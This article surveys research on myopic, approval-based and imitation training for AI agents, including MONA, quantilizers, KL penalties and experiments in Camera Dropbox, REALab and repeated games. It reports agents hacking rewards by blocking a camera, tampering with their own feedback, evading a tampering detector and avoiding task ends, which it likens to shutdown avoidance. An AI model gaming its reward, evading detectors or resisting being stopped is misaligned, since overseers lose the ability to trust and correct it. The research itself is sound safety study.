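Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that long before rating them. He also wanted both overseers to have the same information when the two kinds of training are compared. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use their rewards until a run is finished, so an ordinary overseer could wait as well. Ngo thought semi-myopia was more open to manipulation but still worth exploring because it gives up less performance. Farquhar and colleagues ruled it out for MONA.

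### Are small errors in approval less dangerous?

Shah and Ngo agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce myopic reasoning, because planning ahead can help an agent work out which action will score best. Shah defended the method on other grounds, arguing that small errors in a reward can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

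One of his examples was a racing game in which an agent learned to drive a boat in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating its actions wouldn't have approved of the circling. But Shah largely accepted that a person giving rewards would have prevented this too, so the example is better evidence for replacing an automatic reward with a person than for replacing reward with approval. He thought people are better at giving approval than rewards. Ngo doubted that this would hold for an agent that has to find strategies its overseer doesn't already know.

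It is also unclear what makes an error small, since a single mistaken belief can change many scores. Ngo argued that the relevant error is the one in the process that produces the scores. The number of states an error affects is a poor measure of its size, because that number depends on how one divides the world into states.

Demski used this dispute to ask what "myopic" should mean. Developers could train an agent myopically to copy an ordinary long-horizon learner, and the copy would behave just as dangerously. He concluded that the term is useful only if it refers to training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. He wasn't sure how to define such training.

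He illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical overseer who answers questions by passing parts of them to copies of the same person, who can do the same in turn. The system can still work well if the errors in the answers are unrelated. But if one copy reaches a wrong conclusion about human values and many others build on it, the result could be as bad as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

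The error bounds described earlier support the same distinction. Shah's claim holds up well when errors in the scores are isolated, but much less well when a general belief distorts many scores.

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues give another reason to prefer errors that a single action can exploit. One action offers fewer ways to undermine an evaluation and affects the world less, so they expect a single-step hack to produce useless behavior more often than a disaster. Designers can limit the damage further by making steps smaller, but the overseer must then judge smaller pieces of work whose value depends more on what comes later.

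### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game experts understood that it was brilliant. An overseer rating each move as it was played would probably have rated this one poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

In Go, this is purely a loss, because the reward for winning is exactly what the designers want. In other tasks, a baffling action might be a discovery or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues want to give up the good strategies that nobody can understand in order to avoid the bad ones, but only when the danger is great enough to make this worthwhile.

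This doesn't limit an agent to human performance. It can still work faster than a person, or think of a new strategy and explain why it would work. Christiano also suggested that Hugh could rate how a chess program explores possible continuations instead of rating its final move. Billions of small, well-chosen steps might then produce play far better than Hugh's own. In Go, a search like this might find Move 37. But Hugh would be relying on a search whose result he couldn't check, which is safe only if the search optimizes for the right thing.

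Commenters on the MONA blog post discussed a compromise in which a strong model advises a weaker, trusted model that makes the decisions. The strong model's reward depends only on how highly the weaker model rates its advice. If the weaker model also learns from results, it might discover which unfamiliar ideas work. The objection was that it would learn to accept any advice that brought it reward and stop being a check on the strong model. If it doesn't learn from results, the arrangement is nearly the same as MONA and has a similar limit.

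An agent trained with an imperfect overseer can also lose much more than the ability to take rare, brilliant actions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that, with the best calibrated learned overseer in its small pilot experiments, agents never hacked the reward but showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time. With a perfect overseer, the figure was 99.9 percent.

### Paying for protection against unseen problems

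In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time. They were preparing for more capable systems, whose reward hacking people might not detect. In February, Shah and Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, debated whether this preparation was worth funding.

Roger argued that if long-term optimization causes visible problems, companies will switch to shorter-sighted training without needing research to persuade them. If the problems are invisible, companies have little reason to accept an agent that performs worse. He expected that the first AI systems to greatly accelerate safety research would not have invisible long-term reward hacking. For those systems, he would rather give up performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible.

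Shah replied that a problem can have visible effects even when nobody recognizes its cause. Suppose ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because this makes the program run faster. When the program later fails, its developers conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. If they then try MONA, they may find that the new agent's code causes far fewer bugs. They would then have a reason to adopt MONA without discovering what the first agent had learned.

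Roger found this plausible. He said he would be more favorable to MONA if it reduced performance only very slightly, or if there were decent evidence that it solves invisible problems with catastrophic consequences. Shah agreed that nobody yet knew how much it reduced performance. He thought the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes an agent perform well. He wanted researchers to practice the method before they needed it, because a company that first tried it in an emergency would probably do it badly.

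Steven Byrnes (2025) was more pessimistic, arguing in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that rewarding only visible behavior will eventually produce AI that misbehaves whenever it expects to escape notice. He considered MONA as a way to avoid this but rejected it, mainly because he didn't expect it to produce sufficiently capable agents. His earlier essay, *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, discusses the version of the idea he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, who got it mainly from Christiano.

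Shah responded that even ordinary training rewards only what happens within a limited period, so seeking power shouldn't be rewarded unless it brings results within that period, which was still short in 2025. Byrnes doubted that an agent's plans would stay within the period covered by its training, noting that his ten-year-old had a 30-year career plan. If advanced agents form plans in a similar way, one-step training may not keep their aims short-term either.

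Another participant expected the training period itself to grow, perhaps to a year or even ten. This commenter thought the most valuable tasks would require long memory, and that many would be hard to break into pieces small enough to train on separately.

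## Copying people or searching for the action they rate highest

Training an agent one step at a time does not limit how hard it searches within a step. If a step is writing an email, the agent can choose among far more emails than any overseer could read, and a greedy policy sends the one with the highest score. That email may be excellent, but the scorer may also have overrated it more than any other.

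Suppose a scorer rates a million equally good emails, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-rated email's score will be about 4.9 points too high. If the scorer rated only ten emails, the top score would be about 1.5 points too high.

Errors like these do limited damage. If true quality also follows a bell curve and varies as much as the errors do, about half of the top-rated email's lead is real, so a wider search still finds better emails. Rare, large errors are more dangerous, because a wide enough search finds emails that are badly overrated, and these outscore any good email.

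The risk therefore depends largely on how widely the agent searches. In the 2020 debate about myopic training, Turner distinguished what the best possible policy for a score would do from what training on that score is likely to produce. He thought always taking the action with the highest approval might lead to short-term manipulation, but probably not to long-term power-seeking. Another participant argued that if something bad could receive the highest possible approval, an exhaustive search through every possible action would be a search for actions that resemble taking over the world. This participant agreed that a realistic learner would more likely manipulate only Turner and his immediate surroundings.

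### Three rules for the same choice

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example of a rare error. A system can give any one of three replies to a request. Its score for each reply is weighted 60 percent on true quality and 40 percent on an irrelevant feature, and the third reply has a lot of that feature. The frequencies below can represent how often a person would give each reply.

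| Reply | Frequency | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scorer looks reliable in ordinary use because it ranks the two common replies correctly. An agent could copy the person, sample from the person's higher-rated actions, or search for the highest-rated action.

| Rule | Chance of the third reply | Average true quality |
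|---|---|---|
| Copy the person | 2% | 0.74 |
| Sample from the top-rated half | 4% | 0.88 |
| Sample from the top-rated tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| Take the maximum | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection works better than copying here because it mostly removes the second reply. But choosing the highest-scoring reply works worse than copying.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

An agent can approach the maximum score gradually with *best-of-n*, which draws several candidates from the agent's usual behavior and uses the one with the highest score. In the example, average quality rises from 0.74 with one candidate to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.47 with a hundred. With a hundred candidates, the third reply is among them 87 percent of the time.

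Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in language models in 2023 when they used an imperfect reward model to pick responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found it, and largely removed it by lowering the scores of answers unfamiliar to the reward model. In an exact calculation on a small model, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) found that true reward starts at 0.31, peaks at about 0.68, and then falls toward 0.10 as the number of candidates grows.

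The closest test of a greedy agent with a faulty overseer is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated robot arm that had to move household objects without touching obstacles or people's hands. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed up to 75 short movements. A second program simulated each movement, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the one with the highest score. The researchers then added errors to this program, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters or making the simulated arm respond too strongly.

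Across 60 tasks, picking the best of 75 movements still helped on average, but the errors removed about half of the gain in safe completions and most of the gain in safety.

| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty scorer | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

In some groups of tasks, a wider search led to worse results. When the simulated arm was too responsive, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion on the hardest tasks near people from 82 to 70 percent and increased violations from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the problem clearly, so the results don't indicate how common it is.

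Filtering out movements that the scorer predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. With this filter, the number of decisions that selected an actually unsafe movement still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The scorer had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have caught them.

A softer rule worked somewhat better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies *soft best-of-n*, which draws a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores. When Khattar and colleagues tried it with an arm that was too responsive in simulation, safe completion rose from 47.8 to 52.2 percent and violations fell from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. The best degree of softness depended on the type of error, which designers may not know in advance.

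### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule for choosing actions that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as what people would do in the same situation, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top few percent. An overseer's scores can replace utility in the ranking.

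Suppose people take some harmful action with probability one in a million, and the quantilizer samples from the top 1 percent of what people do. That top 1 percent contains one hundredth of the original probability. Sampling from it therefore makes each action inside it up to 100 times likelier and never picks the others. Even if the overseer wrongly gives the harmful action the highest score of all, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most

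(1 / 1,000,000) / 0.01 = 1 / 10,000

Over 1,000 steps, the chance of taking it at least once is at most 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10 percent. For people, the corresponding limit is 0.1 percent.

Choosing the highest-rated action has no such bound. If the harmful action has the highest score, a greedy agent takes it every time, even if people would take it only one time in a million, or never. A quantilizer based on true human behavior never takes an action that no person would take.

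Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer when the candidates come from human behavior. If each of 100 candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of being the harmful action, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is at most one in 10,000. This protection disappears as the number of candidates grows.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets higher expected utility with the same limit on harm. If a rule were more than 100 times as likely as people to take some action, all the hidden harm could be in that action, and the rule would then exceed the limit. A rule within the limit can therefore be at most 100 times as likely as people to take any action, and it gets the highest expected utility by applying that full increase to the top-rated actions.

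The 10 percent figure covers only harm from a single action. Suppose a harmful plan needs three steps, and people take each step 1 percent of the time, independently. They then complete the plan once in a million attempts. But if the overseer rates each step in the top 1 percent, the quantilizer takes all three every time. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that chose among whole plans would again multiply the risk by at most 100, but the overseer would have to rate those plans instead of small steps.

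Ryan Carey's 2019 essay *when to use quantilization* examined when quantilization beats its alternatives. Copying people is the special case of quantilization that samples from all of their behavior, and choosing the highest-rated action is the opposite extreme. Carey divided an action's value into the part that designers wrote down and the part they left out. The best rule depends on what the omitted part could be.

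If hidden effects can make actions much worse than they look but not better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. Suppose the hidden harm of people's actions averages 0.001. Sampling from the top 1 percent of those actions could raise the average to 0.1, so quantilizing has a better guarantee than copying only if the sampled actions score more than 0.099 higher on average. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximizing may be best. If hidden effects can be enormous in either direction, only copying has any guarantee. Equally great hidden benefits may cancel out great hidden harms in ordinary human actions, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

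Carey thought the last case was the right model for broad, autonomous tasks. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore most convincing for limited tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Farquhar and colleagues add that designers would struggle to choose the right percentage or distribution.

### Copying the overseer

Hubinger's argument for copying is that nobody judges what the agent's email will achieve. With approval, the overseer reads the email and makes that judgment, so an email can score higher by misleading the overseer. With imitation, the overseer writes an email without seeing the agent's, and training measures how much the two differ. The overseer may think carefully about what their own email will achieve, but a manipulative email from the agent scores well only if the overseer would have written something similar. Hubinger thought such an agent could still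 do well on long tasks, because it would be copying someone who plans ahead.

Christiano saw the same attraction in what he called a copycat, which "never does anything you wouldn't do". But his essay *Against mimicry* describes what can happen when the agent can't copy a person exactly. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

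The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully. But the person never takes ten seconds, so a robot that stacks this slowly never matches the person. A robot that knocks the blocks over every time matches the person 5 percent of the time, which makes it the best copy by this measure.

An overseer rating the robot's actions could easily prefer the slow stack. Christiano concluded that the sensible response was to go back to maximizing either outcomes or a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior. He still hoped that someone could fix direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

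A copy also inherits the aims of the original. Demski therefore objected that an agent trained myopically to copy a long-horizon learner would be just as dangerous as that learner. The 2019 essay *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises the same worry about copying people. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that copies them well has probably learned some form of planning too.

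Hubinger replied to Demski that an agent copying a long-horizon learner differs from one pursuing the same reward directly. The copy will reproduce any odd habits the original has, while the other agent will drop them. Shah answered that he, Demski and Ngo saw benefits in an agent that reasons this way, but doubted that myopic training would produce one.

A perfect copy of a harmless person is harmless even if it plans. The risk is a copy that plans as well as the person but has slightly different aims. The difference might show only in situations that the training data didn't include.

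### Staying close to a learned copy

Developers often combine copying with reward. They first train a model to predict what people write, then train it for reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed why this can fail when the original model is only an approximation of the people it copies.

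The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*. For each action the agent takes, the agent's probability of taking it is divided by the reference policy's, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of actions makes each of them 100 times likelier than the reference policy does, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, per step.

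Suppose people never press a certain button, but a model trained on their behavior gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. The quantilizer's guarantee weakens for the same reason. Sampling from the top 1 percent of the model's behavior could raise the chance of pressing the button to one in ten at every step.

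More training data may not help much in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyzed an idealized model that includes every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that people will go on behaving normally. Another is that they will behave normally until some event that has never happened before, then do whatever brings the most reward. Both fit all past data equally well, so the second gets less weight only because it is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, its weight is about one millionth of the first one's, however much data there is. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then do whatever brings the most reward, with only a limited penalty.

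To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. Once both sides were silent, the student reliably gave empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

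The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used very little more. When another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers, it chose the original over the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to a rarity of one in 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubted that teachers are so persistently silent in even that small a share of real conversations.

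This agent added up rewards over the whole conversation, so it could gain from accepting an early penalty for silence. A greedy agent would not accept that penalty for the sake of later rewards. But it would be just as vulnerable to a reference model that gives some probability to things people never do.

A policy can stay close to normal behavior and still be unsafe, even when the reference is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the distance between two policies isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. In a second case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the scoring error lies near the system's ordinary behavior, so even a policy that can make only limited adjustments reaches it and gets a score of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04.

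Cohen and colleagues proposed using a more cautious copy as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person gives it. If three models put the chance of pressing the button at 0, 1 and 2 percent, the cautious copy uses 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, staying close to the cautious copy keeps the agent at least as close to the person. The agent asks less often as it learns, but nobody had a practical way to build such a copy when the paper appeared.

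### How approval can do better than copying

The main advantage of approval is that people can often recognize a good action they would not have found. Suppose an expert doing a ten-step task finds the good action at each step only half the time but always recognizes it. A perfect copy of the expert takes about five good actions, while an agent that considers many possibilities and takes the one the expert rates highest takes a good action at every step.

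Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this in an appendix. The overseer scores each action by the expected return if the agent takes it and the expert acts from then on. This score is Q^π(s, a), where π is the expert's policy. The expert's own choices have an average score of V^π(s), so the highest-scoring action scores at least that much. Since the agent takes the highest-scoring action at every step, its expected return is at least as high as the expert's from every state. Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas copying is a "0-step" improvement.

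The proof requires exact scores, and it shows improvement in the reward the overseer measures, which may not be the outcome people want. If some scores are wrong, choosing the highest-scored action can select an overrated one, as happened with the three replies.

The agent's advantage over the expert is also limited. In chess, sacrificing a queen may win only if the player follows it with ten precise moves. If the expert could not find those moves, the expected return with the expert playing the rest of the game is poor, so the agent never sacrifices the queen, even if it could have played the rest perfectly itself.

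Developers could raise this limit by treating the improved agent as the new expert and repeating the process. After ten rounds, with exact scores, the agent would do at least as well as one that plans ten steps ahead and then hands over to the original expert. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, finds the best long-run policy this way. But if the scores count a flawed recorded reward, each round also lets the agent find longer plans for exploiting it, and enough rounds would bring back the plans that myopic training was meant to prevent.

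## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Researchers who build a simulated world know what they want the agent to do, so they can count exactly how often it cheats. They can also give the agent an overseer with perfect foresight, which no real designer has. Such worlds are good for checking whether a training rule works as the theory predicts, but researchers can learn little from them about how well the rule would work with human judgment. No person rated any action in the experiments below.

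### Longer horizons in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues began with agents that compute their plans instead of learning by trial and error. Their algorithm, value iteration, starts by giving every state a value of 0. Each round then resets every state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and next-state value. After M rounds the values take M steps into account, and the agent acts greedily on them. One round produces a one-step agent, while 50 rounds, enough to cover a whole episode of Camera Dropbox, produce an ordinary long-horizon planner. Because the method finds the best plan within its horizon, an agent's failure to hack can't be due to bad luck in exploration.

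The overseer was also a program. The researchers wrote a second reward function, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for every further box. They computed the best policy for this reward, used the value of each state under that policy as approval, and added this approval to the game's own reward.

With this exact approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box and did not learn to block the camera. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block it.

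To imitate a less reliable overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added normally distributed random errors to the approval. At their noisier settings, these errors are much larger than the difference in intended value between a step toward the right spot and a step away from it, which is only 0.02. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9, the overseer ranks the better step higher only about 51 percent of the time. A one-step agent that follows such scores gets almost no guidance until it is next to a box it can drop into the hole.

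A longer horizon helps here, because the agent can take into account the game's reward for a box that is several moves from the hole. Even with large errors, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons at which agents performed well without hacking, but only because they already knew the hack. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who doesn't know the shortest hack has to guess how long the horizon can safely be, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

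They also tried removing approval altogether. The agents then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided hacks better than agents with very noisy approval. Random scores can reward a move that happens to set up the hack, so a bad enough overseer may be less safe than having no overseer.

These errors were random, so the experiments don't test an overseer whose consistent misconception leads to related errors in many states.

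### Learning and unlearning the hack

Value iteration needs a table of every state, so it can't train agents for large environments. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran ten trials of each type of training. On average, ordinary PPO converged on blocking the camera, while one-step PPO with exact approval converged on delivering one box.

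The second result might occur because approval steers the agent away from the hack before it ever tries it, or because training doesn't reinforce the hack when the agent does try it. The theory of incentives concerns the second explanation. To isolate it, the researchers started one-step training from a policy that always hacked, so the agent already had plenty of experience with the hack. Training removed the hack and taught the intended behavior in about as many steps as learning from scratch. The published graph shows the trial with the highest recorded reward out of three, and the other two looked similar.

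This is good evidence that the training rule stops reinforcing a multi-step hack, at least when approval is exact. Starting with an agent that already hacks is a more demanding test than starting with one that never has. However, the network only had to change its moves on a four-by-four grid, so the result provides little evidence about agents that can reason about their own training.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives figures for the PPO contrast and compares them with its own best result from a learned overseer.

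| | Ordinary RL | One-step training, exact approval | One-step training, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reran the value-iteration experiment but not these full-length PPO runs, so the contrast between 91.5 percent and 0 is a more precise report of the original finding, not an independent replication.

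The learned overseer consisted of simple statistical classifiers trained on 512 examples. Agents trained with it had an average true return of −0.363. An agent that never delivers a box loses 0.01 on each of 50 steps, for a return of −0.5, so this average is about what one would expect if most episodes ran out of time.

The absence of hacking is weak evidence because the hack requires several coordinated moves. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole will hardly ever block a camera and then push in two. All the learned-overseer runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, at most about 0.3 percent of the original training, and most settings had only a single run. With more training, the agents might have become useful or started to hack. A helpful control would be ordinary reinforcement learning stopped after the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking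 couldn't be attributed to the overseer.

### Feedback the agent can pick up and throw

The agent in Camera Dropbox can disable the camera but cannot change the approval it receives. Uesato and colleagues studied agents that can change their own feedback in REALab, a simulated 3D world. Two blocks form a *register*, and the distance between them represents the score the agent receives, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own score. Moving one of the blocks corrupts the next score, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

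In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. The ordinary agent received its true rewards through a register. The one-step agents received approval through a register, from a neural network that had already learned the task with direct access to the true rewards. The network was not designed to penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered with if the score the agent received ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

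| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with rewards it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

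The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is presumably the rate of accidental bumps. One-step approval removed most of the tampering above that rate, but not all of it. Adding decoupling, in which the overseer rates an action drawn independently of the one the agent carries out, brought the policy-gradient agent down to the accidental rate. The Q-learning agent, which stores an estimated score for each action, still tampered at twice that rate.

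The one-step agents without decoupling behaved much as the theory predicts. They did not look for registers, but when they came across one while collecting apples, they threw or carried a block to raise their score and then went back to collecting apples. The benefit of a short horizon therefore depends on how often the agent encounters a chance to tamper during normal work.

Detecting and penalizing tampering worked less well. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering, and it flagged every episode that contained tampering when tested on an agent absent from its training data. They then used it to penalize an ordinary agent and to end episodes when the network gave a high probability of tampering. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without triggering an early end.

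The drop from 78 percent to 26 or 18 percent reflects different feedback as well as a shorter horizon. The ordinary agent had to work out the long-term value of its moves from rewards, while the approval agents received scores that already included it. The comparison between one-step agents with and without decoupling better isolates the effect of decoupling, since both used the same overseer. Most figures are averages of two training runs that differed little, but the ordinary agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three runs.

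The amount of feedback was also unrealistic. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. A person rating one action per second, without sleep, would need more than three years to rate that many.

A second task, Seek-Avoid, shows how much a better overseer can reduce tampering. Agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The ordinary agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while each one-step agent tampered in only 1 to 3 percent, with or without decoupling. For this task, the researchers had trained the overseer to avoid tampering by penalizing it whenever the recorded reward differed from the true one. One-step agents taught by an overseer without this training tampered often, so the short horizon alone was not enough to prevent tampering.

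Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Reaching a state could add a large bonus to the recorded approval, so the agent could find corruption without traveling far. They counted an agent as successful if its true return was more than 80 percent of the overseer's. One-step policy-gradient learning succeeded in 35 percent of the worlds without decoupling and in all of them with it. The proofs for decoupling require that the bonus not depend on which action the overseer is rating. These worlds met that condition, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't test persuasion.

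### A one-step learner that follows a long-run incentive

Decoupled Q-learning needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a tiny world with one honest action and one corrupting action, running the algorithm 100 times with the correction and 100 times without it, from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent favored the honest action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. Without it, the agent did so in 15 runs, even though the overseer still rated independently chosen actions. As the agent's policy changed, it became more likely to ask about the corrupting action during periods when it was also taking that action, so corrupted scores became associated with the corrupting action.

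Krueger and colleagues had found a similar problem in their game against the agent's own previous move, a version of the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gives a higher immediate reward, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Steady cooperation in a learner with γ = 0 is therefore a sign that it is following an incentive the designers meant to exclude.

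In a larger set of 30 Q-learning runs, ten learners cooperated most of the time because of the correlation between successive moves described earlier. Their estimates for the two moves stayed close together, at around −0.07, and some learners still cooperated after 50,000 rounds.

However, Krueger and colleagues had to set up the starting conditions carefully. They gave the learner one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −0.5, and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this kind of setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, but the failure rate of one in three cannot be generalized beyond this setup.

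Selecting among many learners revealed the incentive more readily. Krueger and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 policy-gradient learners. Learners of this kind reliably defected when trained alone. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced the worst fifth of each population with copies of the best fifth, judging each learner only by its reward in the latest round. Large populations and short intervals produced the most cooperation. Cooperation appeared even when they made these replacements after every round, and so never compared rewards over a longer period.

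For example, suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it has now defected twice. A round later, both earn −0.5 while the remaining cooperators still earn 0, and selection starts replacing the defectors. Each learner's latest reward depends partly on what it did before, so selecting the best performers favors learners whose earlier actions raised their later rewards.

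The same thing can happen without rewards or actions in the usual sense. In another test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best guess for each was 0. But guessing more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one perfectly predictable in the next round. With ordinary training, the program still made the best guess for the current round. Adding selection often led it to guess above 0.5 for the second number, which made its current prediction worse but the next round easier.

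*Context swapping*, which rotates learners among copies of the environment, worked well in these simple tests. With it, none of the Q-learning runs settled on cooperation. It also reduced cooperation under population selection to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent when selection was applied to ten learners after every round.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article made a reader more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Each learner trained only to predict which article a reader would click. When Krueger and colleagues selected among 20 learners every ten steps, accuracy rose sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted faster. This extra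 change appeared only in learners that were more than about 60 percent accurate, so testing a weak system could miss a problem that would appear in a stronger one.

Rotating learners among copies of the news service did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. All copies started with the same readers, but the readers in different copies became less alike over time, so what a learner had learned in one copy might not apply in the next. People who supervise an AI system differ at least as much, so rotating learners among them probably would not work as well as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

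These experiments matter for the greedy proposal because each learner's objective was limited to the present step. A developer who checked only the discount factor would have missed the problem, which arose from how the learner averaged its data and how the researchers chose which learners to keep.

### A drive to continue or to stop

In the experiments so far, a long-run incentive caused trouble because agents could influence something they were not supposed to. Knox and colleagues studied a problem that arises even when the agent cannot influence its feedback. It affects an ordinary agent that treats learned advantages as rewards and adds them up, but not a greedy agent.

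To compare the two agents, they simulated people whose preferences followed the regret model. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the paths (one or two moves) and whether the preferences contained random noise. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would perform better in 73 of the 75 runs where performance differed. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal, and their performance differed by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

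| Total score of the best loop | What the summing agent does | If the task ought to end | If the task ought to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Never ends the task | Greedy agent does as well or better | Summing agent does as well or better |
| Negative | Ends the task | Summing agent does as well or better | Greedy agent does as well or better |

This table follows the explanation in the text of the 2023 preprint. The preprint's summary table contradicts that explanation by swapping the two agents. An agent that can gain points forever by circling has no incentive to finish, so it cannot be the better choice for a task that should end.

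Comparisons of equally long paths don't determine the constant added to every score, so whether a loop gains or loses points can depend on which constant happens to be learned. Suppose the correct scores give 0 to every move around a four-move loop. If all scores are raised by 0.2, each lap gains 0.8 points, and an agent that maximizes its total score avoids the end of the task. If they are lowered by 0.2, each lap loses 0.8 points, and the agent hurries to the end.

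Avoiding the end of a task to collect more points is a simple form of the instrumental incentive to avoid shutdown. The scores in these experiments did not reward survival. The incentive came from adding them up, although they are meaningful only in comparison with one another. An incentive to end tasks early can also be harmful, for example if an agent abandons a job it should keep doing.

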